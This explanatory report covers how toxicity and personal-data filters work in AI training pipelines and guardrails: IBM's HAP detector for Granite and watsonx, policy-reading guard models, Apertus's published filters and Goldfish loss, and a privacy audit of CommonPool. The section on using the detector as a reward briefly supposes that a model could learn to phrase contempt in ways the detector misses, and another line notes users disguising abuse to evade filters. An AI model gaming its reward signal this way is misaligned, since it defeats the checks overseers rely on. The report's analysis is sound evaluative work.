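In *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity*, Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee (2024) describe the detector as a small model of the same type as BERT, which Google released in 2018. Models of this type read a whole sentence at once and classify it, but don't write text. IBM trained the detector further on labelled sentences, and it returns a score between 0 and 1. The researchers illustrate the scale with four sentences that begin with "Those people are" and end with "indeed". The table gives the words in between, and its last three columns show which sentences a filter would flag at different thresholds.

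| Words in between | HAP score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very nice | 0.0003 | – | – | – |
| very bad | 0.3588 | Flagged | – | – |
| shamelessly bad | 0.6120 | Flagged | Flagged | – |
| f*cking bad | 0.9836 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

The last three sentences all say that some unnamed people are bad, and the score rises as the wording gets stronger. At a threshold of 0.5, the word "shamelessly" changes the classification from acceptable to toxic. Tillmann and colleagues traced this to the fragment "shame", which influenced the classification most according to the model's attention weights (the numbers that determine how much each word draws on the others). They chose the sentences by hand to explain the scale, so the scores aren't evidence of accuracy.

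Like Perspective, the detector ignores context, because it scores each sentence without the ones before and after it.

### Making the detector fast enough for a whole corpus

A web crawl contains hundreds of billions of sentences, so IBM also built a smaller English detector with four layers instead of twelve. Its researchers used knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and then trained the small model on labelled sentences. IBM Research (2024) released a four-layer version with 38 million parameters for anyone to download, together with a twelve-layer version, *Granite-Guardian-HAP-125m* (2024).

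The first three rows of the table come from Tillmann and colleagues. The last comes from *Hate, Abuse, and Profanity (HAP) Annotation*, part of the documentation for Data Prep Kit, IBM's open-source tools for cleaning training data.

| Test | Twelve layers | Four layers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input on an A100 AI chip | 9.3 ms | 3.9 ms | 2.4× |
| One input on a four-core processor | 63.7 ms | 9.4 ms | 6.8× |
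| 50 files of book text on eight AI chips | 1,958 s | 574 s | 3.4× |
| Tokens per second on an ordinary processor | 1,140 | 6,160 | 5.4× |

On ordinary processors, the gain is larger than the difference in size suggests. About 29 million of the small model's 38 million parameters are in a lookup table that turns pieces of words into numbers with almost no computation. The layers that do the arithmetic have about 9 million parameters, compared with about 85 million in the larger model.

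At 6,160 tokens a second, the small detector would take about 450,000 hours of processor time to process ten trillion tokens. According to IBM Research's *Reinventing data preparation on cloud to scale enterprise AI*, IBM's data team has used up to 100,000 virtual processors at once. If each matched the speed in the test, they would finish in about four and a half hours with the small detector and about a day with the large one.

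The small detector is less accurate than the twelve-layer version, which IBM Research recommends to anyone who needs a better F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall. Both versions cover only English. IBM Research warns that they may miss nuance, make mistakes on text unlike their training data and share the biases that other researchers have found in toxicity classifiers.

### From flagged sentences to deleted pages

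A corpus filter has to turn many sentence scores into one decision about a page. Tillmann and colleagues suggest discarding a page when a certain percentage of its sentences score above a threshold. This rule needs two cutoffs, a score for each sentence and a percentage for the page.

Suppose the council-meeting report has 28 sentences and the 12 reader comments below it are one sentence each. The sentence that quotes the slur scores 0.97, the two abusive comments score 0.85 and 0.99, and everything else scores below 0.3. With a sentence threshold of 0.5, three of the 40 sentences (7.5%) count as toxic. A page limit of 5% would delete the report, and a limit of 10% would keep it along with the two abusive comments.

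Other developers use different rules. The German-first language model in *From Data to Device* (2026) uses the same public word list as C4, in German and English, but drops a page only if listed words make up more than 0.5% of its words. That gives a page of 800 words room for four. Data Prep Kit gives each page the score of its worst sentence. If the example page has 800 words, three of which are on the list, the rules give these results:

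| Rule | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C4: any listed word | 3 words | Deleted |
| *From Data to Device*: more than 0.5% listed words | 0.375% | Kept |
| Share of toxic sentences, limit 5% | 7.5% | Deleted |
| Share of toxic sentences, limit 10% | 7.5% | Kept |
| Data Prep Kit: worst sentence, threshold 0.5 | 0.99 | Deleted |

Scoring a page by its worst sentence puts long pages at a disadvantage, for much the same reason as the C4 rule does. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences. If its mistakes were independent, a harmless page of 40 sentences would have a 33% chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), and a page of 400 sentences would have a 98% chance. With a 10% limit on flagged sentences, the 40-sentence page would need five mistakes to exceed the limit, which would happen about once in 20,000 pages.

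Real mistakes cluster on particular subjects, because a page about sexual health or a harassment trial has many sentences that resemble abuse. The share rule therefore makes more mistakes than this calculation suggests. It also lets through a long page with one vile passage. For example, a book chapter of 400 sentences could include 30 hateful ones and stay under the 10% limit.

### What IBM has disclosed about Granite

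IBM Research's *Granite Foundation Models* (2024) covers Granite 13B, the first model in the series. IBM split every document into sentences, used a detector to score each one for hate, abuse and profanity, and studied the distribution of scores before setting its thresholds. It describes the detector as comparable to HateBERT on public and internal tests.

All the cleaning steps together reduced the corpus by 68%, from 6.48 to 2.07 terabytes. Besides filtering HAP, IBM removed web formatting, duplicates, non-English text and low-quality pages, and blocked sites known for piracy. It doesn't say how much the HAP filter removed, but the share was probably small if 2% to 4% of web pages are toxic, as Mendu and colleagues estimated. Many of the corpus's sources, such as patents, company filings and scientific papers, contain hardly any abuse. US court opinions, another source, may quote threats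 and slurs at length, and IBM mentions no exemption for them.

*Granite 3.0 Language Models* (2024) describes much the same method and reports that IBM removed documents above "a certain threshold". For code, IBM used a simpler method, which *Granite Code Models* (2024) also describes. IBM made a dictionary of toxic keywords, counted how often they occurred in each file, including the comments, and chose a cut-off after studying the counts and reading some of the files. In the same cleaning run, it replaced names, email addresses and passwords in the code with markers.

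None of these descriptions gives a numerical HAP threshold for sentences or pages. IBM does give numbers for other filters, such as those that drop documents in which more than 90% of lines are bullet points or more than 30% end in an ellipsis. An outsider could rebuild those filters but not the HAP filter, even though the HAP detector is public.

Language coverage is another gap. By early 2024, IBM had HAP detectors for eleven languages. Granite 3.0 was trained on twelve, including Czech and Korean, which those detectors did not cover. IBM may have added them since, but the published HAP models in the detector collection its report links to are for English. The effect on the corpus would be small, because Czech and Korean together make up about 0.5% of the non-code documents.

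That language breakdown comes from IBM's answers to a questionnaire about Granite 3 and Granite 4, in the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). CRFM uses such answers to rank AI developers in an index of openness. IBM scored 95%, the highest mark in the index's history and 23 percentage points ahead of the next company, according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. Yet IBM described its technique for filtering toxic text in one sentence, "Classifiers for HAP are used to annotate and filter out flagged data", and received the point for that question.

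IBM also told Stanford that it used Data Prep Kit for the HAP filtering of these models. The public version of that tool records only the worst sentence of each page, so IBM may have moved from the share rule to the stricter one, or it may use a different version internally. IBM could say which is correct and publish deletion counts, because one of its researchers says the company keeps "a record of most of the data we ultimately discard".

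In the questionnaire, IBM also put the cost of building Granite 3 8B at $10 million. Data processing accounted for $4 million of that, twice the cost of the final pretraining run.

Descriptions of the 2026 models give less detail about toxic text. IBM released Granite 4.2 in August after training it on about 15 trillion tokens. *Data Story*, by the data-labelling software company Kili Technology, compiles what IBM has published about the training data. Common Crawl pages made up about 59% of the text in the largest phase of pretraining, but the compilation lists no toxicity filter for them. Kili Technology found that IBM named no individual web datasets and had not yet published the disclosure files it promised. Safety examples made up 0.8% of the approximately 7.2 million samples used in later fine-tuning, or roughly 58,000. IBM probably still filters for HAP, but it has not said how it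 does so for these models.

### Rewarding polite answers and choosing polite words

Tillmann and colleagues also propose using the detector as a reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each and learns to write answers that score higher. The reward would be the non-HAP score, which is 1 minus the HAP score, so an answer with a HAP score of 0.98 would receive 0.02 and a polite one would receive nearly 1.

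The developer has to combine that reward with one for helpfulness, because "Those people are very nice indeed" would score 0.9997 as an answer to any question. The model may also learn to phrase contempt in ways that the detector misses, because such answers get the same reward as harmless ones. Checking for this requires a different classifier or human readers, since testing the model with the detector that trained it would be circular, as in the filtering experiments that used Perspective for both filtering and evaluation. The researchers report no results from training a model this way.

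The researchers give an example of using the detector without any further training. Many language models can use beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and extends the most likely ones. The researchers added each candidate's non-HAP score to the model's own score and picked the candidate with the highest total. They tried this on BART, an open model from Meta, with a prompt that began "Arabs always smell like". The closer a model's score is to zero, the higher the probability it assigns to the sentence.

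| Completion | Model's score | Non-HAP score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obscenity | −1.080 | 0.161 | −0.919 |
| "fire" | −1.308 | 0.326 | −0.982 |
| "garbage" | −1.347 | 0.269 | −1.077 |
| "roses" | −1.407 | 0.860 | −0.546 |
| The same obscenity with a full stop | −1.572 | 0.149 | −1.423 |

With the detector, BART chose "roses" instead of the obscenity it would have chosen on its own. It would still have chosen the obscenity if the detector's scores had counted for less than about 47% of their value.

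The method can only choose among the completions the model generates, so if all five candidates had been insults, it would have picked the mildest. "Roses" is still a generalisation about an ethnic group. The method also doesn't change the probabilities BART assigns to completions, so anyone who runs the model without the detector gets the obscenity.

### Training labels from lists of toxic words

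For languages with few labelled examples, IBM made labels from word lists. Tillmann and colleagues searched IBM's web data for exact matches to lists of toxic words in many languages. They labelled a sentence toxic if it contained a listed word and harmless otherwise, and sampled roughly equal numbers of each.

These labels have the same two kinds of error as the C4 list. A sentence from a medical leaflet counts as toxic if it uses a listed word for a body part, while a formally worded call to expel a minority counts as harmless. Exact matching can also miss a listed word when its grammatical ending changes, which is common in languages such as German and Arabic.

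A classifier trained on such labels can do slightly better than the list. It may learn that insults tend to occur near certain other words, and flag a sentence that contains those words but no listed one. However, the labels don't distinguish a doctor's use of a word from a bully's, so training penalises the classifier for distinguishing them.

To correct this, IBM's researchers also trained one classifier on all their multilingual data, including the sentences labelled by word list, and ran it over hundreds of millions of sentences. Human annotators then removed the false positives from a sample of the sentences it scored as most likely to be toxic. That should help with the medical leaflet, but it can't recover the formal call for expulsion, because the annotators saw only sentences that the classifier had scored highly.

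The equal split between toxic and harmless sentences also affects what a score means. As with Perspective, a classifier that is well calibrated on data that is half toxic exaggerates the risk in ordinary text. If 1% of the sentences in a corpus are toxic, a sentence that scores 0.9 has about an 8% probability of being toxic. Filtering with a threshold chosen for English may therefore delete far too much in another language.

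For languages with no labelled data, such as Japanese, IBM machine-translated English tweets and kept the original labels. A joke or an insult may lose its meaning in translation, so a label that was right for the English may be wrong for the Japanese. The English tweets came from one of two collections in which Sap and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to label tweets in African American English as abusive. The annotators' mistakes remain in the labels after translation, even though the dialect is lost.

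### Checking prompts and answers on watsonx

Watsonx provides the detector to customers as a guardrail. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* explains that the platform splits each prompt and answer into sentences and scores them. If the platform flags a prompt, the language model never receives it, and the user sees the message "[The input was rejected as inappropriate]". If it flags text in an answer, it replaces that text with "[Potentially harmful text removed]".

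Customers can set separate thresholds for prompts and answers. IBM describes a low value such as 0.1 as safer and a high one such as 0.9 as riskier, and a value of 1 turns the filter off. A low value lets less harmful text through, but it can also block harmless text. At 0.3, for example, the filter would block a prompt containing "Those people are very bad indeed", which could come from a schoolchild's essay about pirates.

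False positives at this stage block legitimate work. Suppose a support agent pastes in an angry customer's complaint and asks for a polite reply. The request is harmless, but one sentence of the complaint contains a swear word and scores 0.98. The platform rejects the whole prompt, and the agent has to remove the swearing or ask an administrator to raise the threshold. Content moderators, lawyers in harassment cases and researchers who study hate speech would often have this problem.

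A separate filter looks for PII such as phone numbers and email addresses. Customers can switch it on for prompts, answers or both, but they can't change its threshold of 0.8. It flags PII, which is a narrower task than that of models built to mask personal data in context.

The guardrails detect harmful content only in English, although IBM has built HAP detectors for other languages and trains Granite in twelve languages. The guardrails also don't work with models for programming languages.

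Using the same type of detector on the corpus, the prompt and the answer gives less protection than three independent filters would. A hateful sentence that the detector misses in the corpus can enter the training data, and if the model later generates something similar, the output filter is likely to miss it too. Each layer still catches some content that the others miss, because the thresholds differ and answers contain sentences that were never in the corpus.

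### Guard models that read a written policy

Watsonx customers can also turn on Granite Guardian, one of a newer group of guardrails built from full language models. These models receive the conversation and a description of what to look for, and output a verdict such as "yes" or "unsafe". Developers can also compare the probabilities of the possible verdicts to get a score, then set a threshold as usual.

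A guard model's main advantage over the HAP detector is that it can use the question as context when judging a reply. "Do it tonight, before she gets home" is harmless as a reply to someone planning a surprise party but alarming as a reply to someone planning a burglary. The HAP detector gives the sentence the same score in both cases.

The leading guard models differ mainly in who writes the policy:

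| Guard model | Policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | IBM's list of risks, or a definition by the user | Yes or no for the chosen risk |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | A list of hazard categories | Safe or unsafe, with the category |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Built-in categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Any policy that the developer writes | A decision, after written reasoning |

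According to *Granite Guardian* (2025), IBM trained its guard model on human labels and synthetic examples. The model checks for social bias, profanity, violence, sexual content and jailbreaks, and also checks whether an answer agrees with its source documents. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* adds that users can define their own detectors in a prompt. On watsonx, however, customers can apply Granite Guardian only to prompts. It therefore can't check for several of the risks that IBM lists for it there, such as answers that contradict their sources, because these occur only in responses.

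A written policy is much easier to change than a trained classifier. To make the HAP detector accept slurs in news reports, IBM would have to collect new labels and retrain it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer would add a sentence to the policy, though the model might not follow it. When Mendu and colleagues gave the same prompt to different models, recall varied so widely that developers need to test a policy on each guard model that uses it.

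Published comparisons partly support the case for larger models. In the October 2026 test by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, both sizes of Qwen3Guard were much better than an ordinary toxicity classifier at separating harmless English sentences from hateful ones. The test did not include IBM's HAP detector or the other three guard models in the table. Larger models can still have faults. PolyGuard flagged most of the harmless sentences, and the audit by Stranisci and colleagues found that some guardrails agree with the C4 word list surprisingly often.

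A model with 8 billion parameters can understand more than the four-layer HAP detector, but it does about 900 times as much arithmetic for each token. Stanford CRFM published a timing from IBM that gives some idea of the delay. On one A100 chip, Granite 3.1 8B processed 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each, 256 at a time, and wrote 128 tokens in reply to each. The job took 25.6 seconds, which is 39 requests a second and a wait of roughly six seconds per request. A guard model of that size that wrote 128 tokens of reasoning would cause a similar delay under the same load. The delay would be much shorter if the model wrote a single word or handled fewer requests at a time.

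Chatbots display answers as they write them, so a guard model that needs the complete answer either makes users wait or lets them read the text before it has been checked. One version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by judging the answer token by token. The HAP detector can check each sentence as soon as the chatbot finishes it, taking about 9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

Users can also disguise abusive wording so that filters of either kind fail to recognise it.

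A developer can combine the two kinds by running the small detector on everything and sending only the doubtful cases to a guard model. If 5% of prompts were doubtful, this would cut the guard model's workload by 95%. The combination would help the support agent, whose prompt scores high because of one swear word, since the guard model could identify it as a request for a polite reply. It would not help with a hateful prompt in respectable language, which might score 0.05 on the small detector and never reach the guard model that could have recognised it.

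## Apertus, an open model trained with published toxicity and personal-data filters

Unlike IBM, the developers of Apertus have published the cut-off for their toxicity filter as well as the classifiers. Apertus, Latin for "open", is a pair of language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released them in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In the release announcement, EPFL's *Apertus*, the partners say they took account of Swiss data protection and copyright law and the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

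Both models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe each filter in their technical report, *Apertus*, and have released the scripts that rebuild the corpus, so anyone with enough storage can count what a filter removes. Repeating the training is much harder, since the main run for the larger model took about 6 million GPU hours.

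The Apertus team filtered the data before training because anyone who downloads the weights can undo the safety training. The team did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks and left that to the guardrails of whoever runs it.

### Masking three kinds of identifier

To remove personal data, the team used regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text. They look for email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and IBANs (international bank account numbers), and replace each one with a marker. A typical pattern for email addresses is:

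`[A-Za-z0-9._+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9-]+(\.[A-Za-z0-9-]+)+`

It matches a run of letters, digits and a few signs, then an @, then at least two more runs with dots between them. Here is an invented example:

> Anna Keller, who has epilepsy, lives at 14 Mill Lane. Call her on 079 555 01 23 or write to anna.keller@example.org.

After masking, it reads:

> Anna Keller, who has epilepsy, lives at 14 Mill Lane. Call her on 079 555 01 23 or write to [email].

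The filter leaves her name, illness, street and phone number. Developers could write a pattern for phone numbers, although formats differ between countries. No pattern can find an illness, because people can describe it in any words they like. The email pattern also misses an address if the writer spells out "at" and "dot" to avoid spam.

The team did not mask personal data in mathematical text or code, because the patterns produce too many false positives there. The software version 2.0.14.1, for example, looks like an IP address. Programmers often put their email addresses in code comments, and Apertus will have trained on any that the makers of its code datasets had not already removed. IBM, by contrast, did mask personal data in the code it used to train its Granite models.

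### Removing the most toxic 5% in nine languages

The toxicity filter covers English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese, with a separate classifier for each. A multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, turns a page into a list of numbers, and a small network converts the list into a toxicity score. The Apertus team trained the network on labelled texts published by Arnett and colleagues, with additional comments for Chinese. The labels cover bias based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability, as well as violence and abuse. Because toxic examples were scarce, the team counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero in any of these categories. It then deleted the highest-scoring 5% of pages in each language.

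Like some of IBM's classifiers, these were trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, so their scores exaggerate the risk that ordinary text is toxic. This does no harm when the filter removes a fixed share of pages, because only the order of the scores matters. Each language also loses the same share of its pages, so a badly calibrated classifier can't remove half the Polish text.

However, the share of toxic pages may differ between languages. Suppose three languages have a million pages each, and the classifier ranks every toxic page above every harmless one. The filter deletes 50,000 pages from each language.

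| Toxic share of pages | Toxic pages deleted | Harmless pages deleted | Toxic pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 12% | 50,000 | 0 | 70,000 |

In the cleanest language, four out of five deletions are mistakes, even with a perfect ranking. In the most toxic one, the filter leaves more toxic pages than it deletes. In general, if *p* is the toxic share of pages and *c* is the share the filter deletes, precision can't exceed *p*/*c* and recall can't exceed *c*/*p*.

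Mendu and colleagues estimated that 2.1–4.1% of web pages are toxic. If so, at most 42–82% of the pages removed by a 5% cut would be toxic. Many of the harmless pages removed would probably discuss abuse without promoting it.

The real classifiers will do worse than a perfect ranking. Their training texts come mostly from the old books and newspapers that Arnett and colleagues labelled, which contain no internet slang. Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept the version of each classifier that was most accurate on held-out text, but they don't report that accuracy in their description of the filter. Since the classifiers are public, other researchers could measure their accuracy on modern web pages.

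Even a filter that accurately removed the most toxic 5% of the training data might reduce a model's toxic output only modestly. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 5% of C4 that the Perspective API scored as most toxic, their model's toxic output fell by 9%.

### Text that skipped the toxicity filter

Most of the English web text never went through the toxicity filter. The team exempted FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, two collections of web pages that a classifier had selected for educational value, on the grounds that this selection already excludes toxic text. FineWeb-Edu supplied all the English web pages for the first five trillion tokens of the 70B model's training. If the team sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, about 37% of the 70B model's English web text had passed the filter, compared with about 26% for the 8B model, which followed a different schedule.

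An educational classifier probably excludes most insults and threats, but it is less likely to exclude a racist pamphlet on a history site or a pseudo-scientific essay about inherited intelligence. The quality filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested could not replace a toxicity filter, but those filters did not select for educational value.

Text in the other languages comes from FineWeb-2, a web corpus that covers 1,811 of them. The eight languages with a toxicity classifier account for 53% of its documents. Russian, the largest language at 13%, and Japanese, at 8%, have no classifier. For these and ten other large languages, the team selected pages for quality but did not filter them for toxicity.

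The remaining 1,790 or so languages got neither. The team sampled their pages at random because there was too little text to be selective, so an abusive page in Romansh or Yoruba was as likely to be selected as a harmless one. Building a classifier for each language would require labelled examples, which hardly exist for most of them. The patterns for email addresses and account numbers work in any language because their format doesn't depend on the surrounding words.

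*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026), in the version presented at ACL in July 2026, also charts the losses from the multilingual corpus. Website opt-outs removed 4.9% of the documents, quality selection and random sampling together removed 86.5%, and 8.3% remained. The toxicity filter therefore removed only about 0.3%, far less than quality selection and sampling.

### Applying opt-outs to old pages

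Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may copy. A crawler that respects the file checks it at the time of the visit. If a newspaper allowed crawling in 2016 and blocked AI companies in 2024, a corpus built from old crawls still contains its 2016 articles.

The Apertus team applied websites' AI-crawler opt-outs retroactively to older crawls. In January 2025, it downloaded the robots.txt files of the million English websites and the million websites in other languages that contributed the most text. If a site blocked at least one of the AI crawlers on the team's list, which included OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, the team removed the site's pages from every crawl since 2013.

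Excluding sites that blocked AI crawlers removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. FineWeb-Edu shrank from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-2 from 47 to 45 trillion. Some specialised collections lost more, including one set of mathematical web pages that lost 13.5% of its documents. In the team's breakdown of the English removals, sites that blocked GPTBot accounted for 82% of the documents and sites that blocked ClaudeBot for 44%. Many owners may have meant to refuse only OpenAI, but the team treated a block against any one AI developer as a refusal to all of them.

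These steps are the main difference between Apertus's data and the FineWeb collections it started from. A developer who trains on FineWeb as published also trains on pages whose owners have since opted out and on pages that the Apertus toxicity filter would delete. FineWeb keeps more text, and its users can add such filters themselves, which the Apertus team has made easier by releasing its scripts.

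Retroactive opt-outs depend on publishers, who aren't always the people their pages describe. The bakery owner in the council-meeting report can't edit the newspaper's robots.txt file. Even if the newspaper blocked AI crawlers, its pages might still have been used, because a small-town site might not be among the million largest and the team treated sites without an available file as usable. An opt-out after January 2025 also came too late for this version of the model.

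### Leaving one token in fifty out of the training objective

Some personal and copyrighted text gets through any set of filters, so the team also tried to stop the models from memorising long passages. Normally, a language model trains to predict every token in a passage. With the Goldfish loss, it trains on all but a few:

*L*(θ) = −(1/|*G*|) Σ *G*ᵢ log *P*θ(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x*ᵢ is a token, and *P*θ is the model's probability for it given the tokens before it. *G*ᵢ is 0 for tokens the developer leaves out and 1 for all others, and |*G*| is the number of tokens kept. If every *G*ᵢ were 1, this would be the ordinary training loss.

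Apertus's training left out 2% of the tokens as prediction targets, or about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion. The model still reads these tokens as context for later ones, but it never learns to produce them at that point in the text. A 500-token passage has about ten of them. To recite the passage, the model has to predict all ten from what it has learned about language in general. If it gets each one right half the time, it will recite the whole passage about once in a thousand attempts.

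The team's software has to leave out the same tokens every time a passage recurs. If it chose them at random, the model would train on the missing tokens the next time the passage appeared. The software therefore decides whether to leave out a token using a number computed from a window of 50 tokens, so it always leaves out the same tokens in an exact copy.

The Goldfish loss masks tokens regardless of their meaning, so it needs no classifier, unlike the loss masking that Wang and colleagues used on toxic sentences.

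### What the models memorised

To test the method, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, in the training data. Some appeared once and others up to 128 times. They then gave the finished base models the beginning of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. They scored the similarity with Rouge-L, which measures how much of the original reappears in the right order, even with other words in between. Unrelated passages score about 0.18 because they share common words, and a perfect copy scores 1.

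The table shows the scores after a 1,000-token prompt. The middle columns come from a smaller experiment, in which the team trained Llama-type models with 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens.

| Times in training data | Llama type, ordinary loss | Llama type, Goldfish loss | Apertus 70B, Goldfish loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
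| 32 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 128 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

With the ordinary loss, the smaller model reproduced passages almost perfectly after 128 repetitions. The Goldfish loss prevented most of this without making the model worse at other tasks. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the model scored 50.3% with the Goldfish loss and 49.7% without it.

Apertus 70B stayed at the level of unrelated text throughout, but the Goldfish loss may not be the only reason. The planted passages made up about 2% of the data in the smaller experiment and about 0.01% for Apertus, where trillions of other tokens separated the repetitions. Apertus might therefore have memorised less even with the ordinary loss. Testing this would require training a second Apertus without the Goldfish loss.

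Hernández-Cano and colleagues also checked whether repetitive output explained the low scores. Apertus tended to repeat itself when it always chose the most likely next token, and a model that keeps repeating itself can't reproduce a book's text. Adding some randomness to the choice of token stopped the repetition, but the scores stayed low.

The method failed on famous texts. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works also appear on many websites, with different line breaks and spacing. Even one extra line break changes the number the software computes, and therefore where the gaps fall, so the model can learn from one version what another leaves out.

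This weakness matters for personal data because a person's details often appear on several pages with different text around them. Short strings are also harder to protect than long passages. If a phone number is ten tokens long, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that the Goldfish loss leaves out none of them. The team also planted invented personal details in the training data but gives no results for them. Its published results show that Apertus rarely reproduces books, but not whether it can reproduce Anna Keller's phone number. Other researchers have directly studied how memorisation changes when developers remove personal data.

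### Toxicity and bias in the finished models

The team also tested the chat versions of both models for toxicity and bias. It used a tenth of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and scored the output with Llama Guard 3 instead of Perspective, so the scores aren't comparable with those in earlier studies. It used ToxiGen to measure how accurately the models recognise veiled hostility, where guessing would score about 50%. The questions in BBQ test whether a model relies on stereotypes.

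| Model | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | ToxiGen (higher is better) | BBQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.2 | 80.2 | 63.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2 | 70.3 | 67.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.4 | 78.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5 | 87.4 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0 | 86.2 | 70.8 |

Apertus's scores for toxic output are good, but they are weak evidence of the filter's effect. All but one of the 20 models compared scored below 2, including models whose developers disclose almost nothing about their filtering. The low scores are probably due mostly to post-training.

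Both Apertus models are worse at recognising toxic statements than all seven open-weight models from companies such as Meta and Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text weakens this ability, but filtering may not explain the gap here, because the Apertus filter removed little text and the models differ in many other ways. Some other fully open models did far worse than Apertus. EuroLLM 9B scored 51.5, barely above guessing.

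LinguaSafe, a safety test in twelve languages, allows a rough comparison because the toxicity filter was applied to pretraining data in only two of them, English and Chinese. The test covers crime, explicit content, fairness, privacy and other harms, and lower scores are better. Averaged over these five categories, Apertus 70B scored 48.8 in English and 47.7 in Chinese, while the other ten languages ranged from 46.6 to 48.9. Any safety gain for the chat model in the filtered languages is too small to see in these results.

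The researchers also tested the models by hand, including on claims about private individuals. They found things to improve but nothing they thought justified delaying the release. They did not train a version without the filters, so the filters' effect on either model is unknown.

### Deletion requests after release

People can still ask the developers to remove their personal data after the release. The developers promise an output filter for removing this data on their model card, swiss-ai's *Apertus*, and advise users to download and apply it every six months. In late July 2026, ten months after the release, the filter was still not available, according to the card, which gave an email address for requests.

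An output filter would catch some of the personal data that the three patterns miss, because it could match a particular name or street. It would protect only people who know that the model can produce their data and who write to the developers. The developers of an open model also can't make anyone use the filter. OpenAI can block a name for everyone who uses ChatGPT, as it has done after complaints based on the European right to erasure, but a company that runs its own copy of Apertus has to install each update to the filter itself.

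Publishing the filter could create a new privacy risk, because the filter has to contain, in some form, the details it blocks. A plain list would reveal who had asked for deletion. The developers could publish scrambled versions of the names instead, but anyone could scramble the names in a phone book the same way and look for matches.

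## Personal data left in the CommonPool dataset after cleaning

Apertus was trained only on text, but models that recognise or generate pictures train on captioned images, and a photograph can identify someone even if its caption doesn't. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced CommonPool, one of the largest public collections of captioned images, for a competition in which each entrant picks a subset of the data and trains the same kind of image model on it.

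The curators took image links from Common Crawl snapshots made between 2014 and 2022, together with each image's alt text, the description a web page supplies for people who can't see the image. This gave them 88 billion pairs. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images, succeeded with 16.8 billion, and kept 12.8 billion pairs after filtering. They published a table of links and captions without the images, which users can download from the original websites with a script.

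*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits the personal data left in CommonPool after cleaning. It reports that users had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than 2.2 million times, counting small subsets as well as the full pool.

### Filters, blurring and opt-outs

CommonPool's curators ran captions through the Detoxify classifier and dropped any image-caption pair that scored above 0.1 for insults, threats, sexual content or other toxic text. They used a second classifier to detect sexually explicit images. The two filters removed about 19% of the downloaded pairs.

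Neither filter checked for personal data, so a passport scan, which is neither obscene nor threatening, could pass both. The curators also didn't search captions for email addresses or identity numbers. The Apertus team later ran this kind of search, using patterns for three kinds of identifier.

CommonPool's main privacy measure was blurring faces. A program called SCRFD drew a box around each face it detected, and the download script blurs the area inside each box unless the user changes the settings.

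People can also ask for removal. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the table, offers a search and opt-out tool from Spawning AI. The curators handle other requests through a form run by LAION, a German non-profit that built a similar dataset, LAION-5B. Both routes depend on people finding out they are in the dataset. Websites have little more control, because the script obeys opt-out tags attached to individual images but doesn't check the sites' current robots.txt files.

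Suppose the newspaper illustrated its council-meeting report with a portrait of the bakery owner and put her name in the alt text. The script would probably blur her face, but her name would still be in the caption and the link would still lead to the original photograph.

### Searching one pair in a thousand

Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool in April 2025 with the default settings. It contains 12.8 million image-caption pairs chosen at random, or 0.1% of the full pool. They extracted any text visible in the images and ran it, along with the captions, through Presidio, Microsoft's PII detector. Presidio flagged thousands of supposed government and financial numbers, but many were random strings of digits. The researchers therefore used Presidio and keyword searches only to find candidates, which they then inspected by eye.

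The researchers found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. They found 142 pairs that linked a full name to a person's sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Of these, 139 showed a face, and 20 of the 139 had no box for the script to blur.

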